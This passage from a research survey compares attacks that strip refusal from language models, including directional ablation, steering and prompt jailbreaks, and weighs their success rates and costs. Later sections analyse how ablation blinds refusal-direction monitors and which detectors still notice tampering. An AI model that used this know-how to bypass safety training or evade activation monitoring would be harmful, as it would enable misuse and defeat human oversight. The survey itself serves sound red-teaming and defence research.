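The human check makes these rates stricter than most, but the attack had 32 tries per request while the comparison with no attack was a single reply, which favors the attack. Kuo and colleagues report 85% for abliteration of an unprotected Llama 8B, compared with 20% for prefilling and 13% with no attack, but the 85% is likewise the best result from 96 settings.

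For the cyberattack requests, Jenny and colleagues also tried up to three harmless prompts per request, which raised the success rate from 39.8% to 69.1%. If every request had the same 39.8% chance with each new prompt, three tries would have given 1 − 0.602³ = 78%. The lower result suggests that some requests were consistently harder than others, though the researchers chose the prompts by hand and the tries were not independent. They say such percentages may be misleading and decline to compare theirs with the rates of other attacks.

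### Compliance without better work

Isaac and Gervais (2026), in *Ablating Safety*, asked whether removing refusal makes a model more useful for legitimate security work. They tested three Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 to 3 billion weights, on 30 authorised tasks such as analysing and repairing vulnerable code. They also used 20 general tasks and 10 harmful requests outside the authorised work.

| Change to the model | Security score (0 to 1) | Security tasks refused | Harmful requests answered |
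|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 17% | 10% |
| One random direction removed | 0.47 | 11% | 10% |
| One refusal direction removed | 0.50 | 11% | 47% |
| Four refusal directions removed | 0.51 | 9% | 10% |
| Fine-tuning on security tasks | 0.87 | 0% | 13% |

Removing one refusal direction made the models answer many more harmful requests but barely improved their work on the authorised tasks. Removing a random direction reduced refusals of the authorised tasks just as much but did not increase harmful answers, so only the increase in harmful answers was specific to the refusal direction.

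Fine-tuning on similar tasks nearly doubled the security score, which suggests that lack of skill had limited these models more than refusal had. Likewise, a weak model that an attacker has abliterated may agree to help but still do the job badly.

The figures for harmful requests come from only 30 replies per row, 10 from each model, so the rise from 10% to 47% is from 3 replies to 14. Under the simple scoring rules, a reply counted as harmful if it did not refuse and contained procedural language. Removing four directions produced fewer harmful answers than removing one, which is surprising because Piras and colleagues found the opposite, but the sample is too small to show why.

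### Why ablation can do too little or ruin the output

Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, studied a form of directional ablation that acts only after the last layer. All that remains at that point is to convert the activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary, so they could calculate the effect of the edit exactly. Leaving out a positive factor that does not affect which token scores highest, the result is

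new scores = old scores − √d · κ · f

Here d is the number of entries in the activation, f lists how much the direction raises or lowers each token's score, and κ is the cosine similarity between the activation and the direction. Since d and f are the same for every text, κ alone determines how strongly the edit acts on a given text.

Ideally κ would be large for harmful requests and zero for harmless ones. But last-layer activations share a large part regardless of the text's topic, and the refusal direction may overlap with it. Suppose the first entry of an activation is this shared part, the average harmless activation is (4, 0) and the average harmful one is (3, 3). Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives (−1, 3), which is about (−0.32, 0.95) when scaled to length 1.

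κ is then −0.32 for the harmless activation and 0.45 for the harmful one. The edit changes harmless text that it should leave alone, and acts on harmful requests more weakly than it could. A direction with no overlap with the common part would be (0, 1) and would give values of 0 and 0.71.

Dang and Ngo measured the same pattern in Llama 3.2 3B. The average κ was −0.28 for harmless requests and 0.32 for harmful ones. Removing the common part from the direction changed these averages to 0.00 and 0.58. With the original direction, 86% of replies to harmful requests still opened with a refusal, and the attack succeeded on 10.3% of 240 HarmBench requests. With the corrected direction, it succeeded on 56.7%. The correction also raised the success rate from 33.6% to 62.6% in Llama 3.1 8B, but changed it by at most 2.6 percentage points in six other models.

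Gemma 2 9B had a different problem. Half of its replies became repetitive because the edit changed the token scores by more than they normally differ from one another, so the same few tokens scored highest at every step. The correction reduced the share of repetitive replies to 1%, but the success rate stayed at about 14%. Although Gemma no longer opened with a refusal, it went on to deflect the request in 116 of 240 replies.

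Garbled replies can also distort the success rate. Dang and Ngo gave 120 garbled replies to two widely used judges. The HarmBench classifier labelled 1.7% of them harmful and Llama Guard 3 labelled 98.3% harmful, although the two agreed on fluent replies. Based on Llama Guard's labels, the original direction succeeded 64.8% of the time on Gemma and the corrected one 18.4%. When the researchers counted garbled replies as failures, the rates fell to 15.8% and 17.3%.

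Arditi and colleagues used an earlier version of Llama Guard for their safety score, but their edited models kept almost all their general ability, so garbled text probably did not inflate their results much. They also ablated the direction in every layer, whereas the 10.3% success rate for Llama 3.2 3B comes from a last-layer edit, so it is weak evidence of how well full ablation would work on that model.

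### Prompt attacks on the leading models of 2026

The prompt attack results in the HarmBench table are a poor guide to current models. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, on 50 AdvBench requests. Four established prompt attacks got no harmful answers, while a newer one succeeded on 38% or 36% of the requests, depending on the judge. Safeguards around the model stopped some attempts before they reached it.

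*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counted a jailbreak only if at least four of five judges ruled the reply harmful. A single persuasive message succeeded in 3.00% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8, 0.42% on Claude Fable 5 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. Fixed ways of disguising a request worked far less often, succeeding 80 times in roughly 50,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 and 17 times in a similar number on Fable 5.

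A low success rate per attempt doesn't rule out eventual success. If every try on Fable 5 had an independent 0.42% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries would be about 34%. But the successes may be concentrated in a few requests, as with attack B above, in which case more tries would help much less.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of requests in at least one area of misuse. Universal jailbreaks are the closest prompt-based counterpart to a weight edit, since both use one attack for many requests. The testers found many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

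Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt breaks the safeguards of the models released in November 2026. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the chance was 1.4% for requests about chemical weapons. For Gemini 4 Neon, it was 5.7% for requests about chemical weapons and 6.2% for requests about biological weapons.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that jailbreak prompts raised the average share of unsafe replies from 11.08% to 18.65% across many models and attacks. Three models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than to the plain requests. These averages include weak attacks, but an attacker could choose the attack that works best on a given model.

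### Which rates can be compared

The studies differ in most of the choices that determine a success rate.

| Study | Models | Judge | Chances per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | Llama 2 and Qwen | HarmBench classifier | One reply after the edit; a separate search per request for tailored GCG |
| Che and colleagues, refusal experiment | Nine versions of Llama 3 8B | Automatic grader | The best attack of each kind, with no tailoring to requests |
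| Zhou and colleagues | Four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights | HarmBench classifier | One reply after the edit |
| Jenny and colleagues | Llama 4 Scout | People, after automatic sorting | 32 settings, with up to three harmless prompts in one category |
| Dang and Ngo | Eight open models | HarmBench classifier, with garbled replies as failures | One reply per version of the direction |
| *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* | Three Claude models | Four of five judges | One message, for the persuasion attack |

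The fairest comparisons come from a single study that tests attacks on the same model with the same judge. Arditi and colleagues' comparison of an edit with a shared suffix meets this standard when both are tested with the system prompt. Zhou and colleagues' comparison of plain and front-door edits also meets it. Che and colleagues' comparison is fair for attacks that must work on any request, but it covers only versions of one 8-billion-parameter model.

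Comparisons between studies are much less reliable. Activation Surgery scored 32.8% and the front-door edit scored 99.45%, but this does not show that Activation Surgery is the weaker attack, because the model, requests, judge and number of tries all differed. Results can vary widely even for the same attack and model. Zhou and colleagues measured 17.1% for the plain weight edit on Llama 3.1 8B, while Dang and Ngo, using the same classifier and model, measured 33.6% for uncorrected last-layer ablation, a narrower intervention.

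None of these internal attacks was tested on a leading closed model, so the 99.45% success rate on small open models and the 1.4% rate for prompt attacks on GPT-6.2 Astra don't show that internal attacks are 70 times as reliable. Prompt attacks have low success rates on leading closed models partly because filters screen requests and replies, and those filters could still block harmful answers after someone had removed the model's own refusal. A fair test would run both kinds of attack on the same current open-weight model, with the same system prompt, judge and number of tries.

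## Generality and cost: where each kind of attack applies and what it takes

An attack with a high success rate may still work on only one model, or only for someone who has that model's weights. Attacks differ in the requests they cover, the kinds of refusal they remove, the languages and models they work with, and the forms of access they need. Internal attacks usually work on a wider range of requests than prompt jailbreaks do, but with fewer forms of access.

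A weight edit applies to every request because the attacker makes it before any request arrives. PAIR has to search for a new prompt for each request, and GCG has to do the same when it tailors a suffix to one request. Universal jailbreaks and shared suffixes are closer to a weight edit because they can be reused across requests. But a weight edit can still fail on some subjects. Young compared an older Gemma model with a newer one after direction-based edits, and the newer model kept more of its refusals on a set of requests for malicious code but fewer on the public test sets.

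### Refusals that survive ablation

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found that removing a direction computed from safety refusals leaves many refusals of other kinds in place. The table shows the percentage of requests that three models still refused after the removal, with 47 requests of each kind.

| Kind of request | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crime | 0 | 11 | 4 |
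| Hate speech | 0 | 2 | 11 |
| Professional advice | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Treats the model as a person | 45 | 40 | 47 |
| Has no determinate answer | 45 | 49 | 28 |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 45 | 38 | 28 |
| Incomplete | 34 | 11 | 15 |

After the edit, most safety refusal rates fell sharply, though Llama still refused 43% of one other set of unsafe requests. Rates for the other kinds of refusal mostly stayed between about 30% and 50%, except that Llama and Qwen refused few incomplete requests.

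The researchers tested all three models on requests that the unedited Gemma model had refused. Gemma's refusal rate therefore fell from 100%, while Llama and Qwen may have answered some of the requests before the edit.

The refusals that survive ablation cost an attacker little. A model that cannot process audio still could not transcribe a recording if it stopped refusing, and would probably invent the contents. These refusals matter more to someone measuring an attack, because a test set that mixes them with safety refusals would make ablation look less effective against safety training than it is.

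How widely a direction works also depends on the example requests used to compute it. When the same researchers tested the directions from their 11 categories on refusals of every kind, all but one reversed fewer than 5% of refusals in Gemma. The best directions computed from broader sets of examples reversed 81% in Gemma, 87% in Qwen and 70% in Llama. Broader sets did not always work this well, and one way of mixing the categories averaged only 35% in Qwen.

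### Languages

Most of these experiments use English. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless requests into 13 other languages and tested each model on 572 harmful requests per language. They translated the replies back into English and used a classifier to decide whether the model had complied.

Removing the refusal direction found in English greatly increased compliance in the other languages. Directions found in German, Chinese or Thai worked too. In the three models used for that test, removing any one of these directions raised compliance to around 90% or more in every language where the model had normally refused. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the refusal directions being nearly parallel across languages.

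Yoruba was different because the models already complied with 57% to 83% of harmful requests in that language. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, and tested a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. Without intervention, the model complied with 5% of harmful requests in English, 25% in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik.

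When a model already complies with most requests, a high rate after ablation says little about the ablation. Ivanova therefore measured how much of the remaining gap it closed:

Δ = (c_after − c_before) / (1 − c_before)

Here c is the share of harmful requests that the model answers. A rise in c from 88% to 94% closes half the gap to 100%, so Δ = 0.06 / 0.12 = 0.5.

Removing the English direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 25% to 99%, a Δ of about 0.99. Removing the Belarusian direction worked nearly as well on English. Removing the Bashkir direction had almost no effect on English and lowered compliance in Bashkir from 88% to 72%, a Δ of −1.3. Removing the Tajik direction did not change compliance in Tajik.

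This is probably because the model barely separates harmful from harmless requests in these two languages, so the difference between the averages contains little information about refusal. This hardly limits an attacker, who can use the English direction or write in Tajik, but it limits a defender more. Adding the English direction cut compliance with harmful requests to 1% in Belarusian, but the model still complied with more than 40% of them in Bashkir and Tajik.

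Translating a request is a prompt jailbreak that requires only chat access to the model. Ifebi and colleagues measured its effect in 18 languages. Llama 3.1 8B did not refuse about 8% of requests translated into widely used languages such as Spanish and Chinese, and more than 70% of those translated into languages with little training data. These rates count every reply that a classifier did not label a refusal, so they may include useless replies.

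The effect of changing the script was much less uniform. In Aya Expanse 8B, respelling the translated request phonetically in another alphabet succeeded 98% of the time for Korean and never for Scottish Gaelic. An attacker would have to find out which languages this works for in each model.

### Newer and different models

An attacker can use the same method on many models but has to prepare a new edit for each one, because models have activation vectors of different lengths and represent refusal along different directions.

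Young tested whether that preparation has become less effective on newer models. He or she is not specified, so the surname is repeated where needed. Young edited an older and a newer model in each of five pairs, then counted how many of 972 harmful requests each edited model still refused. After direction-based edits, the newer model's refusal rate ranged from one percentage point below the older model's to 37 points above it. Young also tested an edit that optimises weight changes, without using a refusal direction, so that the model processes harmful requests more like harmless ones. After that edit, the newer model's refusal rate ranged from 26 points below the older model's to 34 points above it.

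Only the OLMo pair showed an increase clearly larger than the variation between repeated runs, and only for direction-based edits. The results therefore do not support a general rule that newer models are harder to edit. Some edits failed badly, and one simple version made a Gemma 4 model refuse more often than before. All the edits had the same limited search budget, so an attacker who searched longer might have done better.

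Size does not seem to offer much protection either. Young cites a comparison of 24 open models in which vulnerability depended on the particular model, especially its safety training and architecture, rather than its size. But the models Young studied have at most 32 billion parameters, and the largest that Arditi and colleagues edited has 72 billion, while the biggest open models of 2026 are many times larger.

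**Reasoning models** refuse partly through the text they write before answering. *Beyond a Single Direction* separated the influence of this text from that of the model's internal activations in an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. On 100 harmful requests that the model normally refused, the researchers steered its activations away from refusal and varied how they treated the written reasoning.

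| Steering | Written reasoning | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original, kept fixed | 39% |
| Yes | None | 70% |
| Yes | Written again under steering | 94% |
| None | Copied from the steered run | 48% |

The original reasoning contained arguments for refusing, which partly counteracted the steering. When the model wrote new reasoning under steering, that reasoning favoured compliance and still had about half the effect after the steering stopped. Someone who controls a running model can leave the steering on while it reasons, so 94% is the most relevant figure for an internal attack. The experiment covers only one small model.

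**Mixture-of-experts models** replace the MLP in many layers with smaller networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Many large open models have this design. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) extended refusal steering to three such models in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*. Steering individual experts produced on average only 54% of the effect of steering the whole layer at the same place, and did even worse when the system prompt told the model to be safe.

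Refusal in these mixture-of-experts models is therefore not confined to a few experts that an attacker could switch off. Much the same is true of attention heads in ordinary models. The router's choices carried a different signal from the one that steering used, so monitoring which experts are active would not replace reading the activations.

### Attacking a model without its weights

Anyone can send a finished prompt jailbreak to any model that accepts text, but an internal attack works only on models whose activations or weights the attacker can access. Arditi and colleagues call this access requirement the obvious limitation of their method, but add that it is also unclear how well prompts found on open models transfer to closed ones.

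Studying one model's internals can still help attack another. Zhou and colleagues collected rewordings of harmful requests and ran them on Llama 2 7B. They chose the rewordings that best preserved the meaning while reducing activity in features linked to refusal, then sent those to two larger Llama 2 models as ordinary text.

| Prompts sent to the larger model | Success on Llama 2 13B | Success on Llama 2 70B |
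|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.4% | 5.2% |
| Random rewording | 24.6% | 20.3% |
| GCG suffix found on the small model | 31.6% | 24.8% |
| Rewording chosen by its success on the small model | 47.8% | 40.5% |
| Rewording chosen by the small model's internals | 58.6% | 51.2% |

Most of the gain over random rewordings came from trying prompts on the small model first, which requires no knowledge of its internals. Reading the activations added about 11 points. By the fixed-token test, this is a prompt jailbreak designed with internal access, like GCG. All three models came from the same developer and generation, so the result is weak evidence about transfer to an unrelated closed model.

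### Steering that weakens refusal by accident

Developers and researchers also steer models for harmless reasons, such as making them more truthful or less inclined to flatter. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested whether vectors made for such purposes affect refusal. They computed each vector from pairs of answers that differ in one trait, such as openness or sycophancy, and added it to six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They then gave the models 100 harmful requests, either plain or with one of two simple prompt jailbreaks.

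On plain requests, steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 points. Combined with a jailbreak, it raised the rate by as much as 57 points or lowered it by as much as 50, depending on the trait. Steering Qwen 2.5 14B with a vector for self-awareness had one of the larger effects, raising its rate of harmful replies to plain requests from 4% to 42%. Adding a simple jailbreak to the steering raised the rate to 80%.

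The names of the traits did not reliably predict the effect of steering. Steering towards sycophancy generally weakened refusal, as one might expect, but steering towards coordination with other AI systems strengthened it. Overlap with the refusal direction predicted the effect much better. For one of the jailbreaks, the cosine similarity between a steering vector and the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in how much the vector changed the success rate in five of the six models, but only 2% in the smallest.

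For example, suppose the refusal direction is (1, 0) and a vector for some other trait is (−0.3, 0.95). Adding twice that vector lowers the refusal component by 0.6. If a harmful request normally produces a component of 3.4 and the model refuses above 3, the component falls to 2.8 and the model answers. Removing the overlap from the vector before adding it would leave (0, 0.95), which doesn't change the refusal component in that layer.

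When Li and colleagues removed the overlap in the same way, the average change in success rate shrank by only 15% to 25% in the five larger models. The overlap therefore causes part of the damage but probably not most of it. The vectors may also act on other directions that affect refusal, and later layers can turn a change that looks harmless into a change along the refusal direction.

The same vectors also changed how often the Qwen models refused harmless questions. A vector opposed to the refusal direction reduced these refusals, while one aligned with it greatly increased them. A company that steers a hosted model could thus make simple jailbreaks more effective for all its users, who would not need access to the activations.

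### The cost of preparing an attack

An attacker must get access to the model, prepare the attack, and run it on each request, and the attack may make the answers worse. For an open-weight model, access requires little more than a download and a computer that can run the model.

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues estimated that their edit could remove refusal from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $5 of computing. The edit needs only requests, whereas fine-tuning needs gradients and, when the aim is to teach compliance directly, examples of harmful answers. According to Young, current methods need a few hundred contrasting prompts and a single graphics processor.

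The $5 covers only computing. It excludes the time a person needs to learn the method, check the result and try again if the edit fails. It also excludes the hardware for running the edited model afterwards, which for a model of that size costs far more than the edit. When someone jailbreaks a hosted chatbot instead, the provider pays for the hardware.

### Time per request and the break-even point

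Zhou and colleagues report how long several attacks take for each request once any preparation is complete.

| Attack | Time per request | What the attack does for each request |
|---|---|---|
| Front-door weight edit | 2.4 seconds | Generates an answer |
| PAIR | About 45 seconds | Queries the model and revises the prompt |
| GCG | About 340 seconds | Searches for a suffix |
| Internal stance manipulation | About 403 seconds | Searches for a change to the activations |

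The slowest attack in the table is also internal. The weight edit is fast because the attacker does the work in advance, but an internal attack that starts over for each request can take longer than a search for prompt wording.

Zhou and colleagues leave the preparation out of the 2.4 seconds and do not say how long it takes. If it takes F seconds, the edit costs F + 2.4n seconds for n requests and PAIR costs 45n. The two are equal when

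n = F / (45 − 2.4)

If preparation takes an hour, F is 3,600 seconds and n is 84.5, so the edit takes less total time than PAIR from the 85th request onward. That point would come at the 15th request with ten minutes of preparation and at the 846th with ten hours. The times come from different hardware. If PAIR took 20 seconds on a faster machine, the edit with an hour of preparation would take less total time only from the 205th request onward.

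This calculation counts failed attempts the same as successful ones. In the same study, the edit succeeded on 99.45% of requests on average and PAIR on 36.4%. If those rates held for every request, a successful answer would take about 2.4 seconds with the edit and 45 / 0.364 = 124 seconds with PAIR. Even with an hour of preparation, the edit would then take less total time than PAIR from the 30th successful answer onward. In practice, PAIR would never succeed on some requests.

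Prompting takes less time than editing the model when a ready-made prompt works on many requests. Someone who copies such a prompt from a website doesn't have to search for one that works, and each answer takes about as long as it would from an edited model. The edit is then worth its hour of preparation only if it succeeds more often or gives better answers.

### How sharing spreads the cost

One person's preparation can serve everyone who downloads the edited model. If the edit takes an hour and 1,000 people, including the person who made it, each send the model ten requests, the preparation averages 3,600 / 10,000 = 0.36 seconds per request. The other 999 people do no preparation and do not need to understand how the edit works.

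Such sharing is common. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) counted 8,608 repositories of modified open models, and the publication Transformer reported in November 2026 that more than 6,500 such models had been available in July. The two counts may use different definitions of a modified model, so the lower figure is not evidence of a decline. Both totals also include copies and variants as separate models, and many may have few users.

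People can share prompts as easily as edited models, but a prompt for a hosted model can stop working when the provider changes the model or its filters. An edited model keeps working once downloaded. However, it doesn't become more capable, and anyone who wants to attack a newer model has to repeat the preparation or wait for someone else to do it.

### Lost ability as a cost

Direction-based edits usually lower general test scores only slightly, but an attacker may care about a particular skill that suffers more. In one of Young's edited models, coding scores fell much more than the average. People making such edits often run a quick check that measures how much the probabilities of the first token change. Young found that a small change did not guarantee a small loss of ability, so an attacker who relies on this check could damage a model without noticing.

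A change in judgement can be another drawback of editing a model. In Fafuła's study, the edited models that made more optimistic predictions about shares also justified their choices at greater length, so a user might trust them more while getting different advice.

Prompt jailbreaks can reduce answer quality more, because the model has to follow the disguise as well as the request. Young cites an experiment on models trained to refuse harmless subjects, so the researchers could check the answers against known solutions. Some jailbreaks in that experiment cut accuracy by up to 92%. A short prompt that persuades the model would probably do less damage than a complicated code or puzzle.

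In another study that Young cites, edited coding models agreed to insert security flaws into programs, but their success depended on their size. An attacker who needs a difficult task done may therefore lose more quality by using a weaker open model than by editing it.

### The price of access to closed models

The same attacker may prefer a stronger closed model, but then getting the weights becomes the main expense. The $5 estimate assumes the attacker already has them. Otherwise, the attacker would need a theft, a break-in or an insider, any of which could cost far more than computing the edit. Each also carries a risk of prosecution that downloading an open model usually does not.

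A fine-tuning service makes access easier, but the customer still has to get the training data past the provider's checks, and the provider can withdraw the resulting model.

For someone with only a few requests, a prompt jailbreak is likely to be the easier way to attack a closed model, even if it takes hundreds of attempts. An insider may find it easier to change the model itself, because they already have access, which is the hardest part, and one change could remove refusal for every later request.

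## What a monitor on the refusal direction can see

If an insider removes refusal from a hosted model, the prompts in the company's logs look the same as before. The activations do change, so the company could measure them while the model runs. A refusal-direction monitor takes an activation x, computes its component along the refusal direction r̂, and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold τ:

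s = r̂ · x, with an alarm if s > τ

The monitor usually reads the activation from one layer, at the last token of the chat template, just before the reply begins. Its calculation takes almost no compute compared with running the model.

A probe trained on requests that people have labelled harmful or harmless can use any part of the activation that helps separate the two. But the refusal-direction monitor uses only the component that directional ablation removes.

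Suppose the first entry of an activation is the refusal component and the second represents harm. A harmful request produces (6, 5) and a harmless one (1, 0). The monitor uses only the first entry, so it scores them 6 and 1, while a probe that uses only the second scores them 5 and 0. Ablating the refusal direction sets the first entry to 0, so the monitor then scores both requests 0, while the probe's scores stay the same.

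A real probe may overlap with the refusal direction. If it multiplies both entries by 0.7 and adds the results, ablation lowers the harmful request's score from 7.7 to 3.5 and the harmless request's score from 0.7 to 0. The harmful request still scores higher, but a threshold of 4 would no longer catch it.

### The argument that ablation defeats the monitor

The case against the monitor is short:

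1. Ablation removes the component of every activation along the refusal direction.
2. The monitor reads only that component.
3. Harmful and harmless requests therefore get the same score, and the monitor cannot tell them apart.

In a hypothetical example, harmless requests score 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and harmful ones score 6, with a standard deviation of 1. The monitor flags any score above 3. If the scores follow bell curves, it flags about one harmless request in 30,000 and misses about one harmful request in 740. After ablation every score is 0, so the monitor flags nothing.

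Removing the refusal direction hides the attack from a monitor that reads the activation after the intervention, uses exactly the direction that the attacker removed, and reacts only to high scores. A company can change all three of these properties.

Whether a monitor can detect a refusal signal depends partly on where it measures. During ablation at run time, it may still find a signal if it reads a step's output before the attacker's code subtracts the component along the refusal direction. The signal will probably be weaker than usual, because later steps work from activations that the attacker has already altered. After a complete weight edit, the monitor will find no signal in a step's output, because the edited steps never write along the direction.

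The company could also run each request through a separate, unaltered copy of the model. A small experiment did this with Falcon3 1B, an open model with about a billion weights. Ablation raised the number of harmful prompts the model answered from 2 to 94 out of 100. A classifier running on the unaltered copy then blocked 99 of the 100 prompts. It compared a few dozen entries of the activations with a stored pattern and sent suspicious prompts to a second stage, in which the copy wrote a verdict.

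The 99% figure is therefore for both stages together, on prompts from the same collection as the training prompts. It shows that ablating one copy of a model does not affect a detector on another copy, but it does not show what a detector could read in the ablated copy. This arrangement also requires a second model to process every request.

The choice of direction matters because ablation only partly removes the component along a different one. If the monitor uses a direction m whose cosine similarity with r̂ is c, the score after ablation is

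m · x′ = m · x − c(r̂ · x)

With c = 0.5 and scores of 6 and 1 along both directions, the harmful score falls to 3 and the harmless one to 0.5. The gap shrinks from 5 to 2.5, and roughly half the harmful requests would fall below the threshold of 3. If c were 0, the scores would not change in that layer, but later layers could still carry over some of the effect.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) gives some evidence that other information remains readable after a refusal direction is removed. Removing the direction from the weights of one layer reduced refusal of harmful requests from 57.5% to 0% in an OLMo model, from 100% to 0% in a Qwen model and from 90% to 47.5% in a Llama model. Probes for moral content were 100% accurate in all three models before and after the edit.

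However, these probes were trained after the edit. They show that the information was still present, but a probe trained before the edit might have needed a new threshold. An edit to a single layer is also milder than ablation throughout the model.

### When a low score is suspicious

The monitor in the example flags only scores above 3. A company could also flag any score outside the range 0.02 to 1.98, which covers about 95% of harmless requests. After ablation, every score is exactly 0, so this alarm would go off on every request. It would also go off on about 5% of harmless requests in an unaltered model.

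Several requests together give much stronger evidence than one. The average of 20 harmless scores normally varies with a standard deviation of only 0.11, so an average of 0 would be about nine standard deviations too low. The lack of spread would be even more striking, because normal scores differ from each other by about 0.5 and these would all be identical. An intervention that left ordinary values in place would not show this pattern.

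An alarm that goes off when requests score 0 along the refusal direction works better the more unusual that score is for the model. Marshall and colleagues found that harmless requests can have a substantial component along this direction, which suggests that 0 is often unusual. But the alarm can only show that something has changed inside the model. It can't pick out the harmful requests, because after the change the harmless ones score 0 too.

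All of this assumes that the attacker doesn't control the monitor. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home can leave the monitor out. An insider who can overwrite a hosted model's activations may be able to switch off a monitor that runs in the same program, so the company would need to keep the monitor, or at least its records, under separate control. Flipping bits in the model's memory from another program on the same graphics processor does not by itself give an attacker access to the monitor.

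### How the scores differ between attacks

The table continues the example, with a difference vector of length 5 for steering. The monitor reads the activations after the intervention.

| Change | Typical harmless score | Typical harmful score | Requests above the threshold | Other sign of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 6 | Harmful | None |
| Persona prompt or adversarial suffix | 1 | About 1 with the attack | Harmful requests without the attack | None in other users' scores |
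| Directional ablation | 0 | 0 | None | All scores are identical |
| Steering away from refusal | −4 | 1 | None | Harmless requests score far too low |
| Steering towards refusal | 6 | 11 | Nearly all | Many false alarms |
| Complete weight edit | 0 | 0 | None | All scores are identical |

A prompt jailbreak affects only the conversation that contains it, so the company has to detect it from that conversation. An internal attack on a shared model can affect everyone's scores, and the company then has thousands of measurements from ordinary traffic. In this respect an internal attack is easier to notice, even though no single harmful request stands out.

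Some prompt jailbreaks do not lower the score. Chua and colleagues found that successful PAIR prompts can leave the refusal component high, so a monitor could flag a request that the model went on to answer.

Steering often acts in only one layer. A monitor in an earlier layer would still give a harmful request a score of 6, and comparing that with the score in a later layer would reveal the shift. Ablation in every layer removes this difference between layers. So does a complete weight edit, although in the architectures where normalisation restores part of the removed direction, the scores would shrink instead of falling to zero. A weight edit also permanently changes the model's files, which the company can check separately.

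### An image border that imitates ablation

The most direct test of these ideas comes from models that accept images. In *SteeringFrames*, Bissenali, Kang and Gkioxari (2026) trained a border to go around any photo. They recorded a model's activations while ablating the refusal direction, then adjusted the border's pixels until the border alone produced similar activations. They did not change the text of the request. Other borders imitated steering towards refusal, flattery or an "evil" persona.

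The researchers used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the refusal direction separates harmful from harmless requests. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. If two harmful requests score 6 and 4 and two harmless ones score 5 and 1, the harmful request scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. In the ablation example, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5.

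In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the refusal direction's AUROC fell from 0.99 without a trained border to 0.55 with the border trained to imitate ablation. A monitor that flagged high scores would have been almost useless, as the argument implies.

Bissenali and colleagues also tried an alarm for unusual scores. They used an untrained border to measure the normal range of scores along a direction, set the alarm to allow 5% false alarms, and tested it on 96 new prompts. When the alarm used the direction a border had been trained on, it went off on 91% to 100% of the prompts, depending on the border. For random directions, the median rate was between 6% and 49%. A border of random noise set off the alarm on at most 7% of prompts, so the alarm responded to the steering and not just to odd pixels.

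The company would not need to guess the direction exactly, because alarms on directions for other personas often went off too. They did so because the persona directions overlap, with cosine similarities between 0.12 and 0.48.

The researchers also tested fixing the component along the trained direction at its normal average in every layer. The border that imitated steering towards refusal had cut the model's accuracy on questions about images from 65.6% to 4.2%, and this correction brought it back to 57.8%. The correction may help less against imitated ablation, because giving every request the same average component would not restore the difference between harmful and harmless requests.

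The border is an imperfect substitute for an internal attack because it reaches the model through the input and affects only conversations that contain the image. One version also left about 30% of the usual refusal component in place. Even so, the experiment shows that the refusal direction can become nearly useless for recognising harmful requests and still be a good place to look for signs of interference. The simple argument treats these two tasks as one.

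### Detectors that read several layers and tokens

Many jailbreaks have already weakened the refusal signal by the last token, but a detector can also look at earlier tokens. Hu and colleagues built the Sparse Activation Localization Operator (SALO) to use the refusal trajectory, which is the pattern of refusal signals across earlier layers and tokens. SALO arranges the complete activations from a group of layers in a grid of layers by tokens. It slides small filters over the grid, each covering three neighbouring layers and two, three or five neighbouring tokens, and bases its score on each filter's strongest response.

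Using the strongest response matters because the signal may appear at only a few tokens. If the signal is 8 at two tokens and 0 at the other 48, the maximum is 8 but the average is 0.32. When Hu and colleagues replaced the maximum with an average in Llama 3.1 8B, detection of AutoDAN, an attack that evolves readable jailbreak prompts through many small changes, fell from 100% to 0%.

SALO was trained on about 5,500 prompts, after known jailbreaks were removed. Its threshold was set so that it wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless requests in XSTest, many of which sound dangerous. The table shows the percentage of attacks that SALO and a simple linear probe each detected.

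| Model | Detector | Plain harmful request | Prefilled reply | GCG | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Linear probe | 99.0 | 96.5 | 82.9 | 99.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | SALO | 99.0 | 99.4 | 88.3 | 98.8 |
| Mistral 7B | Linear probe | 98.7 | 68.1 | 71.0 | 32.0 |
| Mistral 7B | SALO | 99.0 | 99.4 | 96.5 | 98.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Linear probe | 93.4 | 87.3 | 64.2 | 98.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SALO | 98.3 | 98.8 | 85.4 | 100.0 |

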